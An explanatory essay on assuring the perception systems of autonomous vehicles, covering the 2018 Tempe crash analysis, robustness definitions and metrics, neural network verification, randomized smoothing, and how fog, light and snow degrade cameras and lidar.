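# Robust Perception and the Assurance of Safety-Critical Intelligent Systems

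## How machines perceive, and how perception goes wrong

A machine's perception system is the set of sensors and software that turns raw signals into a description of its surroundings, which the machine then acts on. Driverless taxis have one, as do many drones, surgical robots and weapons. Older automated systems include London's Docklands Light Railway, which runs without drivers and has a good safety record. As McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues point out in *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024), however, physical barriers keep people off its tracks and a signalling system controls the traffic. A driverless car on a city street lacks these protections, so its software has to identify what is around it. It usually does this with a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote.

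Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence others can inspect, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Uncontrolled settings and software that nobody wrote line by line both make it hard to achieve. Most of the measured evidence comes from automated driving, as does an unusually complete record of one perception system failing.

### From sensor to brake

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, with an operator on board to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to work out how each stage of the software had responded to her.

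The car carried cameras, lidar and radar, still a common combination. A camera records the light that a scene reflects or gives off. It captures colour and fine detail, so cars use it to read traffic lights and road signs, but a single image does not measure distance directly. Lidar fires pulses of laser light and times their return, which gives the distance to each point the light hits. Together, these points form a "point cloud", a three-dimensional model of the scene. Lidar does not need daylight. Radar times the return of radio waves in the same way. It also measures speed, from the shift in the echo's frequency, and it works through rain, fog and dust that would block a camera's view, though it usually gives a coarser outline than lidar. The lidar on Uber's car had a range of over 100 metres. Waymo (2021), the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, reported a range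 of 300 metres for its own lidar.

Companies still disagree about whether a car needs all three sensors. Tesla relies on cameras alone. Waymo argued in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that cameras are not enough, and one of its executives told Axios that visibility was far better with all three sensors than with any one removed (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Neither source gives figures for that comparison, and Axios pointed out that strict standards would also benefit a company with Waymo's head start.

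The software behind the sensors traditionally works in stages, which *To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025) describes. Detection finds objects in the sensor data, draws a box around each and gives it a label such as "pedestrian". Tracking links the boxes over time, so that each object keeps its identity and its speed and heading can be estimated. Prediction extends each track a few seconds ahead. A planner then chooses a path and a speed, and a controller operates the steering and brakes.

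At some stage the software has to merge the data from different sensors, a step called fusion. In *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing*, Malvezzi, Pestarino and colleagues (2026) fuse late, detecting objects separately with camera, lidar and radar before the tracker combines the detections. Their tracker also corrects for the delay between a measurement and the resulting detection. This correction matters on ordinary roads too, because a car at 45 mph covers two metres in a tenth of a second.

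In Tempe, radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 110 metres away. The system then classified her and predicted her path as follows:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and unknown, alternating | neighbouring lane and standing still, alternating |
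| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its path |

The sensors detected her in good time, but the later stages of processing failed. Whenever the software changed her label, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving sideways. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It could predict a mid-block crossing only for an object that kept the label "pedestrian", which she never received.

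By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car's plan to steer around the pedestrian was no longer feasible. The software then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it was worried about false alarms, and after that began only a gentle slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared and limited how fast the braking could build up. Even with both limits, a car travelling at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop. The car was travelling at almost exactly that speed 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was still 74 metres away from her.

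Stratil and colleagues see this as the general weakness of staged software, in which a mistake in detection passes into tracking and prediction, and useful context is lost between stages. Some developers have therefore dropped the stages. According to Axios, Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building "end-to-end" networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands. But nobody can easily tell what such a network took an object to be, so the NTSB would have had no table of labels to study if the car had been purely end-to-end. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the company's intermediate approach, in which one large learned model fuses the sensor data but still outputs explicit objects, and a separate layer checks the paths the model proposes.

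### Training data, test data and the world outside both

Developers train a modern detector to find pedestrians using examples rather than a written description of what a pedestrian looks like. They collect recordings, called the training data, and people or other software draw a box around every pedestrian in them. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers over many passes through these recordings until its boxes match the marked ones. The developers score the model on other marked recordings, called the test data, which they hold back from training.

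A good test score is evidence that a model will perform well, but only on data like the test set. The training and test sets usually come from a single collection, so they share streets, cameras, seasons and labelling habits, and a model can rely on any of these without anyone noticing. When the data a model receives in use differ from its training data, engineers call the difference distribution shift.

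Researchers test how well a detector handles unfamiliar data by training it on one dataset and testing it on another. In *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception*, Bhowmick, Özeren and colleagues (2026) trained the same camera-based pedestrian detector from scratch seven times, changing only the data. Versions trained on a mix of real recordings and computer-generated scenes were more robust to a change of dataset than versions trained only on real datasets such as KITTI and BDD100K. Changing the dataset reduced the performance of their lidar detector more than that of the camera detector.

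When a detector's score drops on an unfamiliar dataset, some of the drop may come from differences in how the datasets label objects. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) separates changes in the labels from changes in the images. If one dataset labels a cyclist as a person and another has a separate label for riders, a detector can find the cyclist and still be marked wrong. Few headline comparisons separate the two kinds of change, so they are a poor guide to how many people a car would miss.

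More data of the same kind does not reliably help a model perform well on other datasets. In the infrared tests of *LYNRED Mobility Dataset Multimodal Detection Subset (LYNRED-MDS)* (2026), models trained on a dataset far larger than most of the others still did poorly outside it. *Audio-Based Pedestrian Detection in the Presence of Vehicular Noise* (2025) cites two earlier comparisons in which general-purpose object detectors transferred better than detectors trained narrowly on pedestrians. These results hint that variety matters more than volume, though they are thin evidence for a general rule. The US standards institute NIST, in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), asks developers to pair any accuracy figure with a test set that represents the conditions of expected use, which is hard to build for a city street.

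### Misses, false alarms and wrong positions

A detector can miss an object that is there (a missed detection, or false negative) or report one that is not (a false detection, or false positive). It can also find a real object but put it in the wrong position, and an error of one metre is enough to move a person from the kerb into the lane, or out of it. A detector can also give an object the wrong label, and the Tempe crash showed that this error can be serious too.

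Misses and false alarms trade off against each other. A detector gives each candidate object a confidence score, and its developers choose the score above which the car responds to it. Lowering that threshold means fewer missed people but more unnecessary braking. Lala (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the example of a shape in the road that could be a plastic bag or a person. Braking for a bag gives the passengers a rough ride, but failing to brake for a person leaves someone injured or dead. Unnecessary braking can also endanger the driver behind. Uber faced the same trade-off when it chose a one-second delay, which favoured fewer false alarms.

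Lala also estimated how rare misses would have to be for a car to match human drivers, starting from the American rate of 5.5 deaths per ten million hours of driving. On an easy highway, where he assumed ten safety-critical decisions an hour, the car could miss roughly one in 18 million. In city traffic, darkness or bad weather, where he assumed a hundred decisions an hour, it could miss roughly one in 180 million. He noted that a miss rate of one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 counts as excellent for most learning algorithms.

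The comparison is rough. It treats every miss as a death, which makes the target too strict, since a car's detector gets many looks at the same pedestrian each second and can usually miss one without harm. But Lala also notes that drivers probably make critical decisions more often than he assumed and that failures of perception do not cause every road death, both of which call for a stricter target. The size of the gap is unknown, but an excellent benchmark score clearly does not establish that perception is reliable enough.

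### Fault, error, failure

Engineers had terms for such chains of events well before learned detectors arrived. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system stops delivering correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause, or supposed cause, of an error, and it can lie dormant until some input activates it.

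In the Tempe crash, the fault was a design rule that disregarded an object's history when its label changed. The rule had no effect while labels stayed the same, but the system's changing labels for a woman pushing a bicycle activated it. The resulting error was an entry in the car's model of its surroundings that showed her as an object standing still or travelling along the next lane. The perception system failed when it passed that entry to the planner. A component's failure acts as a fault in the larger system, so the chain began again in the car as a whole. The planner worked from a wrong path, and the car did not brake. Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, calls the step from fault to error activation, the step from error to failure propagation, and the step from failure to a new fault causation.

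Avizienis and colleagues observe that people often recognise a deliberate design decision as a fault only after it has led to a failure. Uber changed one such decision after the Tempe crash, and its software now keeps an object's tracking history. Avizienis and colleagues also distinguish failures that come with a warning from "unsignaled" ones. The perception failure in Tempe was unsignaled. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and every part worked as designed.

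With learned components, the fault that starts the chain is harder to identify. Uber's engineers could find their rule and rewrite it. But if a detector misses people in wheelchairs because its training data contained hardly any, no line of code is wrong, and whether the fault lies in the data, the training or the decision to deploy is a matter of judgement. "Correct service" is also harder to define because, as McDermid and colleagues note, training on examples never defines the objective directly. The international standards body ISO gave AI its own cause-and-effect chain and its own classes of root cause in the draft of *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024).

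### Hazards, and three words for different virtues

Whether a computer error can cause harm depends on the machine's situation. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. In Tempe, the hazard was that a car was travelling towards a person at 44 mph with no slowdown planned. If the woman had been behind a fence, the same wrong entry about her would have been an error without creating a hazard. A system or component is safety-critical if its failure can cause death, serious injury or comparable damage. This depends on how it is used, so the same pedestrian detection software is safety-critical in a car but not when it sorts holiday photographs.

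A product can easily have one of robustness, reliability and resilience without the others. A driverless shuttle's detector is robust, for example, if it finds pedestrians as well in rain, fog and low sun as on a clear day.

The shuttle is robust, but it is neither reliable nor resilient. Robustness is the degree to which a system keeps functioning correctly under a stated set of perturbations, which are changes to the input that don't change the right answer. Reliability is the probability of operating without failure for a stated exposure under stated conditions. The shuttle is unreliable because its computer freezes about once every forty hours, even in fine weather. Resilience is the ability to maintain or recover essential functions when something happens outside the design assumptions. The shuttle lacks it because its designers never planned for a freeze and nothing else on board can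 stop the shuttle.

Definitions of robustness vary. NIST's definition includes uses that nobody initially anticipated, which overlaps with resilience, while Avizienis and colleagues define robustness as dependability with respect to external faults. A reader who finds "robust" in a manufacturer's file therefore needs to know what the system was robust against.

The distinction determines what evidence the official who must approve the shuttle should demand. The fog tests are sound, but they would mostly miss the freezes, which show up only over long hours of running. Somebody has to cause a freeze on purpose to learn what happens after one. The repairs also differ. More varied training data would not fix the computer, and an independent emergency brake would make the freezes survivable but no less frequent. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given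 use, has to cover the evidence and repairs for each problem separately. In 2018 Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving tests of automated cars, and the NTSB recommended that it create one, with a group of experts to judge each application before the state issued a permit.

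## What robustness means and how it is measured

A network that reads traffic signs can score 99% on its test data and look robust or fragile depending on how the pictures are then altered. In *Robustness testing of AI systems*, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) trained such a network on photographs of German signs, along with a smaller one that scored 97.4%. For each kind of alteration, they measured the share of test pictures that a network still read correctly in every altered version they tried. Both networks scored at least 93.9% for random speckle, rotation and uniform changes of brightness. When every pixel could change slightly and independently of its neighbours, the smaller network scored about 50% and the 99% network almost zero. Both scored very low with stickers on the signs. Combined changes usually lowered scores more than single ones. For example, shifting the picture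 gave a score of 94.7% and rescaling it 93.0%, but doing both gave 85.5%.

A claim that a network is robust must name the changes, their maximum size, and the property of the output that must hold despite them, so none of these figures is the network's overall robustness. Even with these specified, robustness is a matter of degree. *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023) describes a system only as more or less robust than some alternative, for a given task in a given environment.

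Robustness has to include correctness. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) distinguishes stability, where no permitted change to the input alters the classifier's answer, from robustness, where the answer must also be correct. A classifier that reads every sign as "50 km/h" is stable on all signs but robust only on actual 50 km/h signs.

Researchers mostly use three measures, and these can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

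### An average over many corruptions

The simplest measure damages the test pictures in a fixed set of ways and averages the results. If f is the classifier, x a picture, y its correct label and c a corruption from a set C, then

average-case robustness = average over c in C of P[ f(c(x)) = y ]

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known test of this kind. It consists of photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes, altered by 15 types of corruption, including snow, frost, fog, JPEG compression and several kinds of noise and blur. Each type has five levels of severity, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the test set.

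Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each network's errors by those of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012:

corruption error for c = (sum of the network's error rates at severities 1 to 5) ÷ (the same sum for AlexNet)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 results, expressed as a percentage. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower scores are better. ResNet-50, a network from 2015, scored 76.7. Its best result was 57, under changed brightness, and its worst was 89, behind simulated frosted glass. It scored 66 in fog.

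ResNet-50 made only 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean pictures, but its lead was smaller on corrupted ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a relative measure, which subtracts each network's error on clean pictures and so counts only the errors that corruption adds. By that measure, the newer networks were hardly more robust than AlexNet.

ImageNet-C gives all 15 corruptions equal weight, although the paper that introduced it defines robustness by weighting corruptions by how often they occur in the world. Evaluating a shuttle in a foggy harbour town requires different weights from evaluating one in a desert. An average can also hide a single condition in which the model fails almost every time.

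### The worst case within a limit

A worst-case measure gives credit for a picture only if no permitted change can produce a wrong answer:

worst-case robustness = share of pictures x for which f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ b

Here δ lists the change to each colour value in the picture. The bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the whole list, and b is the limit on that size. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so a limit of 1/255 lets every value in an ordinary digital picture move by one step. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L0 norm counts how many pixels changed.

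This measure grew out of security research, where an attacker calculates the change that does the most harm. Testing can only give an upper bound on the score. If a search finds a harmful change, the system is not robust on that picture, but if the search finds none, a better one still might. Hendrycks and Dietterich noted that new defences often fell quickly to new attacks, which is one reason to want proofs of robustness.

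### Accuracy when the data shift

Average-case and worst-case tests both alter existing images. Using a system in a new city or with a new camera gives it entirely new images, and nobody can write a formula for how these differ from the original ones.

Scoring this fairly is harder than it looks. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of a network A that scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on shifted data, and a network B that scores 90% and 76%. B does better on the shifted data, but it lost 14 points where A lost 5. Their measure compares each network with what its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect:

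effective robustness = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

In this formula, acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted data. The function β, which Taori and colleagues fitted to 78 standard networks, predicts a standard network's shifted accuracy from its ordinary accuracy. Suppose standard networks with 80% ordinary accuracy typically reach 68% on the shifted data, and those with 90% reach 80%. Then A has an effective robustness of +7 points and B has −4.

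Across 204 networks, most techniques meant to improve robustness did not help on naturally occurring shifts. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, but the gains were small. The notable networks scored 1 to 2 points higher than expected on newly collected test pictures, and one network trained on 300 million pictures did slightly worse than expected.

Effective robustness can also mislead on its own. On near-identical video frames, networks trained to resist attacks were on average 6.7 points more accurate than expected from their ordinary accuracy. But their ordinary accuracy was low, so the expected accuracy was low too. ResNet-50 networks with that training were 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than ResNet-50 networks without it.

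Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic image damage was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural shifts. A good score on images with computer-generated fog is therefore poor evidence that a shuttle's detector will work well on unfamiliar streets.

### Large vision models, and people

Developers now train vision models on hundreds of millions or billions of pictures from the web, and these models do much better on ImageNet-C. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) suggest that the training data explains the improvement. Many web pictures are blurred, noisy or badly compressed, so the models have probably been trained on the kinds of distortion that ImageNet-C uses. To test this, they designed six distortions that rarely occur online. One rebuilds the picture from small tiles of other photographs, one covers it with scraps of other pictures, and one brightens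 and darkens it in a checkerboard pattern. They tested 58 vision models, plus GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and had 19 people sort the same kinds of pictures into the same 16 classes. The table gives the percentage correct, averaged over five intensities.

| | All six distortions | Mosaic | Checkerboard | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model (EVA-G) | 67.5 | 48.8 | 97.2 | 53.4 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 42.8 | 80.1 | 36.5 |
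| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 34.9 | 84.4 | 38.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9 | 28.0 | 23.4 | 7.0 |
| Best person | 55.2 | 58.0 | 63.4 | 35.7 |
| Average person | 47.0 | 50.8 | 53.1 | 29.1 |

The best models now match or beat people at recognizing strange pictures, whereas a few years earlier they fell far short. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024 and are several generations old, so the table probably understates what current general-purpose models can do. The comparison is narrow, though, because participants saw each still picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on an icon, while a driver watches a moving scene.

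The practice explanation has some support. When Li and colleagues trained one model on the new distortions, its score on stickers rose from 24.6% to 67.4%, so familiarity alone can make a model look much more robust. But the other models were almost certainly not trained on these distortions, so their high scores suggest that some of the progress is real.

People and models also fail on different pictures. The overlap between their mistakes scored between 0.15 and 0.45, on a scale where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means mistakes on exactly the same pictures. A picture that looks easy to an engineer may therefore be hard for the model.

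Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, found examples of this in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. They tested 11 open models, most with between 4 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), under 133 kinds and degrees of damage. A severe loss of brightness lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on average, while mild glass blur, which a person barely notices, lowered it by 8.1. The worst losses, up to 34 points, came from warping the picture and from resampling it, which image-processing software does routinely. Turning pictures upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 severe corruptions, but that result needs some care because the questions stayed the same, and a flip can change the right answer to a question about what is above what.

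Saxena and colleagues also tested the models without pictures. On a test of expert knowledge, one small model scored 31.5% with the pictures and 24.4% without them, and damaging the pictures raised its average score very slightly. A model can look robust to bad pictures because it hardly uses them. The study did not test people or the leading closed models, so it does not show whether they share this weakness.

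### Proving the worst case

To prove worst-case robustness, a tool has to cover every permitted version of a picture at once. It does this by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers.

A toy network takes the brightness of two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and reports a pedestrian if its output y is above zero. It has two intermediate units, h₁ and h₂, each of which outputs zero when the weighted sum of its inputs is negative. Many real networks use this rule, called ReLU. The table shows the range of possible values at each stage of the network when each pixel may change by up to 0.05, and then by up to 0.1.

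| | Original picture | Changes up to 0.05 | Changes up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.4 |
| h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.9) | 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.3 |
| y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.6 |

For changes of up to 0.05, y stays above zero, which proves that the network keeps reporting the pedestrian. For changes of up to 0.1, the calculated range for y extends below zero, so the proof fails even though the network still reports the pedestrian. The low end of that range, −0.1, assumes that h₁ is 0 while h₂ is 0.3, but no picture produces both values. h₁ reaches 0 only when two pixels are at 0.5, and h₂ is then 0.1.

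Better methods keep track of how the units depend on the same pixels. *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) starts from intervals like those in the table and tightens them with linear bounds, which replace the bent ReLU rule with straight lines. In the toy network, h₂ is never more than 0.75(x₁ + x₂ − 0.9) + 0.075. Substituting this bound into the formula for y gives y ≥ 0.25x₁ − 1.75x₂ + 0.8, whose lowest value in the permitted range is 0.05. This is enough to prove that no permitted change to the pixels makes the network miss the pedestrian.

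Treating the cases separately gives the exact answer. When h₂ is zero, y is at least 0.2; otherwise y equals 1.1 − 2x₂, which is at least 0.1. Each unit that might be on or off doubles the number of cases, so twenty of them make about a million. Practical tools therefore combine bounds that are quick to compute with selective splitting into cases.

An annual competition shows how far neural network verification has progressed. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 3,618 problems. The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but its size overstates the field's progress. Only 18 of the problems concerned VGG-16, with six hours of computing time for all of them together, and their inclusion does not mean that any tool solved them. These problems also varied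 greatly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) explains that some let a single pixel change and others let every pixel change.

Vision transformers, the design behind many large vision models today, appeared mostly in very small versions. The two that classified photographs had 68,000 and 76,000 parameters and no more than three layers. They classified about 60% of clean pictures correctly and were tested on changes of one brightness step per value. The smallest model that Saxena and colleagues tested is about 50,000 times larger. The competition's object detector was a cut-down version of YOLO that worked on pictures of 52 by 52 pixels. It passed if at least one of its boxes still identified the object, which is a lenient test for a car, because a car also needs to know where the object is.

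Verification tools may improve quickly. The runner-up in 2026 was a tool that its team had built in two months with an AI coding agent. But like other software, verifiers have bugs, so the organisers include problems with hidden counterexamples. If a tool answers "proved" on one of these, it is faulty. A subtler problem is that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while computers round, so results very close to the boundary can change with the hardware and software.

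A sound proof of robustness usually covers only images close to one particular image, and a car's camera never records the same image twice. Wang and colleagues define global robustness, which requires small input changes to have small effects anywhere in the input space. Checking this is much harder, and existing methods handle only small, simple networks. Their method also assumes that perception is exactly right on undisturbed input. If the network misjudges the original scene, a proof of stability guarantees only that it will also misjudge slightly disturbed versions of that scene.

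### Randomized smoothing

A method called randomized smoothing avoids the problem of size by ignoring what goes on inside the network. It replaces the network f with a vote: add random noise to the picture many times, run f on every noisy copy, and return the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 how stable that vote is. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and f gives the winning answer with probability at least p (which must be above one half), then no change with an L2 norm smaller than

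R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies.

The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the picture, and f gives the winning answer on a share p of it. Changing the picture moves the cloud. The vote is easiest to flip when a flat boundary separates the winning answer from all the others. For a share p of the cloud to lie on the winning side, that boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) from the centre, so the vote cannot flip until the centre has moved at least that far.

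If σ = 0.5, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness, and p = 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the certified radius is 1.16. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing all of them by the same amount a gives an L2 norm of a × √150,528, or about 388a. A radius of 1.16 therefore allows a change of 0.003 in each value, which is 0.3% of the brightness range and less than one step in an ordinary digital picture. But the same radius covers any change to a single value, since no value can move by more than 1.

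Even this small guarantee is hard to obtain. The network must give the same answer on 99% of copies whose noise has a standard deviation of half the brightness range, which usually takes special training. Nobody can calculate p exactly, so the certificate relies on a sample. Being 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99 requires about 690 noisy copies in a row with the same answer. That is practical for a laboratory audit, but much less so for a car that needs a fresh answer many times a second. The guarantee also applies only to the vote, so a car that runs the plain network does not get it.

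### Proofs about weather

One objection to pixel budgets is that weather can change an image by more than they allow. Berghoff and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that formal methods mostly handled small, independent pixel changes, that even rotations were difficult, and that proving robustness to the wrong changes could create a false sense of security.

A thin haze shows how far apart the two are. If a picture's values typically differ from the colour of the haze by 0.3, blending in 1% of haze moves each value by about 0.003, which is already enough to reach the radius of 1.16.

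Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, answered the objection by building a tool that describes the haze itself. It replaces each pixel value x with

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

where C is the colour of the haze and ε its density, from 0 (clear) to 1 (nothing else visible). Every pixel may move a long way, but they all move together as ε changes. A verifier then has to cover a single line of pictures and not a ball with thousands of dimensions.

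In tests of two small networks on six speed-sign pictures, the largest pixel change a network could safely tolerate was a poor guide to how much haze it could withstand. The largest safe pixel change was between 0.002 and 0.010, while the haze needed to cause an error ranged from 0.225 to 0.830. On one picture, one network tolerated larger pixel changes but the other withstood more haze. On another, both networks had the same pixel limit, but one withstood twice as much haze.

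Most of the time, ordinary testing found the same haze limit as the proof. The exception was a photograph of a truck, which one network correctly labelled in clear air. Testing put the first error at a density of 0.365, where the network called the truck a bird. The verifier found that it had already called it a car at 0.072. The answer was right again by 0.18, and the test, which tried only selected densities, had skipped over the gap. Anyone testing a detector in light and heavy fog could miss a failure in between in just this way. (The network got only 49% of clean pictures right, so a good one might have fewer such gaps.)

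So proofs are not confined to pixel budgets, but these results are limited in scope. Paterson and colleagues proved results only for haze, on small networks, using 30 pictures of 32 by 32 pixels at a time. They tested blur and contrast but proved nothing about them. Their haze is equally thick everywhere, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones.

Other teams have extended the approach. The competition problems that Kaulen and colleagues describe include tiny camera movements indoors and a slanting distortion of handwritten digits, which a second network had learned to produce. The proof for the digits covers only the distortions that the second network can generate, so someone still has to show that no others occur in the real world. For a car's main detector on a wet night, Berghoff and colleagues' objection still holds in practice, and the evidence has to come from testing.

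### Fog too dense to see through

The definition of a perturbation as a change that leaves the correct answer unchanged is hard to apply to very dense fog. A pedestrian behind the fog is still there, so the label "pedestrian" is still correct, but the camera image no longer contains any sign of one.

Ignoring this problem produces meaningless results. At ε = 1, every picture in the haze experiment is the same solid colour, which the two most accurate sign-reading networks both labelled "50 km/h". Their accuracy on 50 km/h signs therefore hardly fell as the haze thickened, and this class measured as the most robust of the seven. A verifier could correctly prove that the network labels such a sign "50 km/h" at every haze density, including ε = 1, where the sign is not visible.

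One fix is to include only perturbations that leave enough information in the image to determine the right answer. People are the natural judges of this, but they are unreliable because they can miss information that models can use. In the strongest version of one LAION-C distortion, which redraws the image as bent vertical lines, people beat every model that Li and colleagues compared them with. Yet training on such images raised one model's accuracy from 19.4% to 90.0%, so the images contained far more information than people could use. Some of that information may not have come from the object itself. When stickers hid about nine-tenths of an object, some models still identified it, probably from the background. Relying on the background can raise a benchmark score, but a system can't safely infer from a zebra crossing that somebody is on it.

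A second repair is to count "cannot tell" as the correct output beyond a stated density, and "50 km/h" as a mistake. This suits a vehicle better, because the vehicle can respond to "cannot tell" by slowing down, but a detector that outputs "cannot tell" too readily will stop traffic unnecessarily.

The limit depends on the sensors as well as the fog. A car that has radar as well as a camera may still be able to find the pedestrian, so fog that makes the task impossible for the camera can still be a fair test of the car.

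## What weather, light, sensor faults and altered objects do to perception

Fog reduces the contrast of camera images and weakens the light that returns to a lidar, but it hardly affects radar. Most other disturbances affect sensors just as unevenly, so a car can lose one sensor while another works normally. Engineers who know the physical cause of a disturbance can choose better tests and judge whether a simulated version resembles the real one.

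### Cameras

In darkness, little light reaches each pixel, and random variation in the signal makes the picture grainy. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves during it, and a car at 45 mph travels 40 centimetres in a fiftieth of a second. Glare from a low sun or oncoming headlights can drive pixels to their maximum value, and software cannot recover the detail lost there. Dirt or water on the lens blurs or blocks part of the view, often the same part in frame after frame, so capturing more frames may not help.

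In *S2R-Bench*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a camera-based car detector on clear recordings and tested it on real disturbances around Beijing. It apparently scored 38.8 out of 100 on undisturbed pictures. It scored 22.4 in strong light, 15.0 when mist or dust had blurred the picture, and 7.9 in fog.

Fog blocks some of the light from an object and scatters other light into the camera. The share of light that gets through d metres of fog is

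P = exp(−αd)

where α measures how thick the fog is. If α = 0.02 per metre, 37% gets through 50 metres of fog and 14% gets through 100 metres. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, add fog to simulated camera pictures by blending each pixel with the colour of the fog, as Paterson and colleagues did for their proofs. Here P is the share of the original colour that remains, so the haze thickens with distance. By convention, visibility ends where 5% of the contrast is left, which in this fog is at about 150 metres.

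*Putting Image Manipulations in Context* (Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues, 2018), a study from Carnegie Mellon University, used depth measurements from paired cameras to add realistic haze and defocus to pictures of people. Changes that a viewer could barely see sometimes made detection collapse. In the worst pictures, one detector could find the person only at a threshold that let through at least a thousand times as many false alarms. Those detectors are long out of date, but mild glass blur also harmed the models Saxena and colleagues tested, which suggests that the weakness has not entirely gone.

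### Lidar in fog and snow

A lidar pulse travels through the fog to the object and back. With α = 0.02, the fog lets through 37% of the light when the object is 25 metres away, 14% at 50 metres and less than 2% at 100 metres.

These are shares of light, not of detected points, because a lidar records a point only if the echo stands out from the noise. Dark objects therefore disappear first. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter, 2019) gives one lidar's range in clear air as 120 metres for a surface that reflects 80% of the light and 50 metres for one that reflects 10%. If echoes weaken with the square of the distance, apart from the effect of fog, this fog cuts those ranges to roughly 47 and 28 metres. Uber's test car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph, so with these ranges it could not have stopped in time for the darker object.

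Droplets also reflect light back to the sensor (backscatter). If a droplet's echo is stronger than the object's, the lidar records a point in mid-air and misses the object behind it. Bijelic and colleagues saw a cloud of such points around the sensor when they tested four car lidars in a French fog chamber. At visibilities below 40 metres, the lidars' detection range was well under 25 metres, even for a target that reflected 90% of the light. More laser power extended the range in thick fog but risked overloading the detector in clear air.

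Some of this loss comes from signal processing rather than the fog itself. Lidars normally keep only the peaks of the returning signal, and *Fog-FWL* (2026) reports that in dense fog this discards most of the returns from objects. Keeping the whole signal might recover them, but the project has not yet published results for object detection.

Falling snow adds false points too. Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, estimated that snowflakes produced an average of 9% of the lidar points in winter recordings from Michigan and 7% in a Canadian collection, and at most 28% in any one frame. The five detectors they tested generally got better at finding cars as the snow got heavier, although one would expect the opposite.

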